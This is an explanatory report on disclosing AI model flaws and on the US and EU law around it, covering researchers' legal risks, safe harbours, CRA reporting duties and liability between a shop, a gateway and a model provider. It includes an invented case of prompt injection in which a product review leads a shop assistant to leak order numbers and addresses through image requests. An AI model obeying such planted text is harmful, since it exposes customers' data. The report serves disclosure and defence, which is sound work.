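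Honest reports about model behaviour may be the most likely to be mistaken for invented ones. A maintainer can often dismiss an invented SQLite flaw by checking whether the code it describes exists. But a real jailbreak that works 2% of the time will usually fail when a busy employee tries it once, so it will look invented. An easier reporting form could make this worse by attracting more reports. Researchers who tested FLARE-AI warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood it, and suggested software that groups them by meaning.

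### What to say about the layer and the confidence

A good report separates what the researcher observed from what they think caused it. For the invented shop assistant, it could say:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A review can make the assistant leak an order number | 18 leaks in 40 tries on a test copy of the shop | High |
| The model can do this without the shop's code | 17 leaks in 40 tries through the API, with a reconstructed context | High |
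| The chat window lets the data out | Requests on the researcher's server, which stopped when the researcher blocked outside links | High |
| The shop's code makes the model more likely to obey | A difference of 2.5 points, plus or minus about 22 | Unknown |
| Other shops with the same plugin have the flaw | Not tested | Plausible |

The last two rows are as useful as the first three because they show the plugin's vendor what to check next and make it harder for any of the companies to dismiss the whole report over one wrong guess.

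The report should also give the model's name and version if known, the access channel, the location, the dates of the tests and the complete inputs and outputs. Researchers need to save this material before they contact anyone, because the provider may change the model once it hears of the flaw. They should also tell each company who else has received the report and the planned publication date. The shop, the plugin's vendor and the provider can then compare their logs and may find evidence that the researchers could not.

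## What does the law require of vendors and allow researchers to do?

Coordinated disclosure depends largely on goodwill. The law limits how researchers can look for flaws, and new EU rules are starting to require some vendors to report and fix them.

### Legal risks for someone who only sends prompts

Terms of service affect black-box testing most directly, because researchers must accept them to open an API account. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, point out that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that broad readings can deter researchers. Recovering a model's final layer could count as reverse engineering, and a fingerprinting test with 600 automated queries as automatic data collection. Jailbreaking a model violates the provider's usage policy almost by definition.

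The provider can enforce its terms without suing anyone, by closing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers' accounts. A banned researcher can't reproduce the flaw or check the fix. Someone who tests a shop's assistant as an ordinary visitor has no account with the provider to lose, but the attacks reach the provider through the shop's account, so the provider might suspend the shop instead.

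Computer misuse laws, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the US, prohibit access without permission. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021) by ruling that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Breaking a provider's terms is therefore unlikely to be a federal crime by itself. A prompt injection that opens another customer's records is much riskier, because those records are off limits to the tester. Researchers can avoid this risk by using their own test accounts and invented data.

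In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy binds federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue and states have their own laws. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing a chatbot for biased or harmful answers. HackerOne has urged the department to cover good-faith AI research too.

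### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024, it turned down a proposed exemption for AI research. An official explained that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

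According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, despite the refusal, the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201 by themselves, so researchers who use only those techniques don't need an exemption. But the decision doesn't protect them from account bans or claims for breach of contract.

Extracting an encrypted model from a phone app is a harder case because it may require bypassing a technical protection. A separate exemption allows good-faith security research on computer programs in devices the researcher lawfully acquired. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as a computer program, or whether copyright protects them.

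### What a safe harbour covers

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised research.

To be protected under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, research must aim to avoid harm, and extortion never counts as good faith. A company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't add any products to the programme's scope.

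The biggest gap in the AI safe harbour is that it covers only systems the company owns or controls. A shop could authorise tests of its chat window and system prompt, but not of the gateway or the provider's model. The researcher usually can't tell in advance which layer a prompt will affect, and every prompt that reaches the model also passes through the other companies' systems. The shop's promise of support might help in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't restore an account the provider had closed. Researchers therefore need to get permission from each company or test the model separately under the provider's rules.

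Companies also make their own promises to researchers. OpenAI says on its security page that it values "hackers acting in good faith" and invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, with detailed rules on a separate page for its bounty programme. IBM's safe harbour policy (IBM, 2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". Such wording fits an attack that steals data much better than a study of harmful advice. Many vendors don't accept that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, so researchers who study jailbreaks can't be sure that these promises cover them.

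Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model, such as having one model write attacks to test another.

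Disclose.io expects any harm to research from the bills to be indirect. Developers that must guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from authorised testers. The bills concern catastrophes, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but developers' filters act on individual requests. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to helping researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

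### When the EU rules for vendors begin

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | From September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, checks on components, and telling a component's maker about flaws | From December 11, 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for certain harms caused by defective products, including software | To products that go on the market after December 9, 2026 |
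| AI Act | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products | From August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It treats whoever markets a product under their own name as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for AI models. An assistant that leaks data through prompt injection could therefore have a vulnerability under EU law even if nobody issues a CVE for it.

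Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability once they learn of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's private report doesn't trigger this duty, and neither does a demonstration on a test copy. Manufacturers report through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

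A manufacturer that learns of an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, weekends included. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

The European Commission considers a manufacturer "aware" once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Reaching that certainty may take time if a flaw appears in only 2% of tries. The reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records of what they tested and when.

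Fines can reach €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €600 million. The smallest companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, share any fix it has written, and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The manufacturer also doesn't have to report a flaw that the component's maker already knows about, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

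### Does a model reached through an API count as a component?

Whether the CRA applies depends on the product. An app that customers install on a phone is in scope, but a website that they only open in a browser generally is not, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. A WordPress plugin may be in scope even when the shop's website is not, because the shop installs the plugin on its own server. The plugin's vendor is then the manufacturer, but the CRA's duties for manufacturers don't apply if the vendor gives the plugin away and doesn't make money from it.

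The CRA also covers remote processing that a product needs, but only if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design. For a shopping app, this would normally include the shop's own server software but not a model rented from OpenAI or Google.

The rented model could still be a third-party component. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidance as treating a necessary outside cloud service "more like a third-party component", so the manufacturer must assess its risks and exercise due diligence. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* reaches a similar conclusion from the final guidance, using cloud storage as its example.

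But the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* separates components inside a product from outside systems it relies on. Due diligence applies to the components, while for outside systems the manufacturer is expected to make the product itself withstand their failures. A model on someone else's servers has features of both. The shop should probably check the model as it would a component, but it is unclear whether the shop will have a legal duty to tell the provider about a flaw. The case for such a duty is stronger when the model's weights come inside the app.

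Either way, the shop can't pass its responsibility for the app's security to the provider. CMS's *AI in every product* says the same, and adds that it makes little legal difference whether a company rents a model through an API or uses an open one.

The provider may have fewer duties under the CRA than the shop, because software that runs remotely is generally outside its scope, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). NIS2, another EU law, applies to cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* warns that the two laws may still overlap for remote processing. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the courts may have to settle these questions.

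### The AI Act and product liability

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document what their models can and cannot do and give that documentation to companies that build on the models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents.

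The rules for high-risk systems put most of the responsibility on the company that builds the system. Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration* explains that the builder must answer for the whole system, even if another company designed and runs the model. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. These duties apply to uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. An assistant that answers questions about jackets would not normally be high-risk, but one that decided who could pay in instalments might be.

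An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, the dates given in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a broad pause. For example, the documentation duties for general-purpose models remain in force.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation, and EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, so it can cover a website assistant that falls outside the CRA. A digital service that a product needs in order to work can count as a component, so a rented model would probably qualify. An injured person could then sue both the product's manufacturer and the model's provider,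 and recover the full amount from either if both are liable. The provider could avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the product around the model.

Victims may not have to trace the flaw to a layer themselves, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that there was a defect, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

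The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It does not cover a privacy violation alone, so it would help the family of a child burned after following an AI toy's advice more than a customer whose address leaked.

### An invented leak through a gateway

In January 2027, a European retailer discovers that an attacker has collected the addresses of 300 customers. The assistant in the retailer's phone app sends questions to the retailer's server, which passes them through a gateway to a provider's model. Nobody knows yet which of these layers leaked the addresses.

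The retailer can't put off reporting the leak until it finds the cause. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers. The gateway and the provider must promptly tell the retailer if they discover a leak of data they process on its behalf.

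The retailer is also the app's manufacturer under the CRA. The responsible layer may determine whether the retailer should report an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, but the first warning is due within 24 hours in both cases. If the assistant existed only on the retailer's website, the CRA would generally not apply to the retailer, but the GDPR would.

| What the investigation finds | Who can repair it | CRA report from the retailer | Who probably bears the cost |
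|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed a malicious review, and the app sent addresses out in image requests | The retailer soonest; the provider could make the model harder to fool | Actively exploited vulnerability | Mainly the retailer |
| A flaw in the gateway exposed the retailer's requests to another customer | The gateway | Probably a severe incident | The gateway, if the retailer can prove it |
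| A flaw in the provider's serving layer exposed stored requests | The provider | Probably a severe incident | The provider, if the retailer can prove it |

Because this happens before December 2027, the CRA doesn't yet require the retailer to report the flaw to the component's maker. Reporting it would still be sensible, since other shops may have it too.

Customers can claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. They can usually claim against the retailer first, which avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The gateway and the provider, which process data for the retailer, are liable only if they broke their own legal duties or the retailer's instructions. A company that pays the full amount can recover the other responsible companies' shares from them.

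Tracing the flaw to the responsible layer therefore matters less for the customers' claims than for the later dispute between the companies. To win that dispute, the retailer may need logs that only the gateway or provider holds, and its contract may limit how much it can recover. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to review their supplier contracts so that they can get the information they need about vulnerabilities.

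### Should the deployer or the provider answer first?

People who use the app know the retailer's name and may never have heard of the gateway. If they had to identify the faulty layer before making a claim, many would get nothing. That is a good reason to make the deployer answer claims first, but it doesn't show that the deployer should bear the final cost.

The deployer also decides what the model can read and do. CMS notes that, with commercial models, the vulnerability typically arises in the integration rather than in the model. But it also warns that a provider's update can change a product's security overnight. A retailer that tested its assistant carefully in March may be running a different model in April without knowing it, and it could not repair a flaw in the gateway by changing its own code.

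The case for giving the provider more responsibility is that it can improve every product that uses its model, and it usually has more money and expertise than a shop. But the provider doesn't control what each product allows the model to do, and retraining would probably reduce leaks but not eliminate them.

More liability might also make providers check their customers more carefully. When PIRG posed as a toymaker, only Anthropic asked what it planned to build. Stricter checks could keep some dangerous products off the market, but they could also shut out small developers and independent researchers, who use the same kind of account.

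On balance, the deployer should be the first to answer to the public, because it is the company people can find and it can often stop the harm soonest. That is fair only if the deployer can recover its losses when the fault lay in another layer. Providers and gateways should therefore have to announce changes that affect security, keep relevant logs for a set period and share them after a leak. The AI Act will require some cooperation of this kind for high-risk systems, but most AI shop assistants fall outside those rules. A large retailer may be able to negotiate such terms in its contracts, but a small shop that signs up with a credit card usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.
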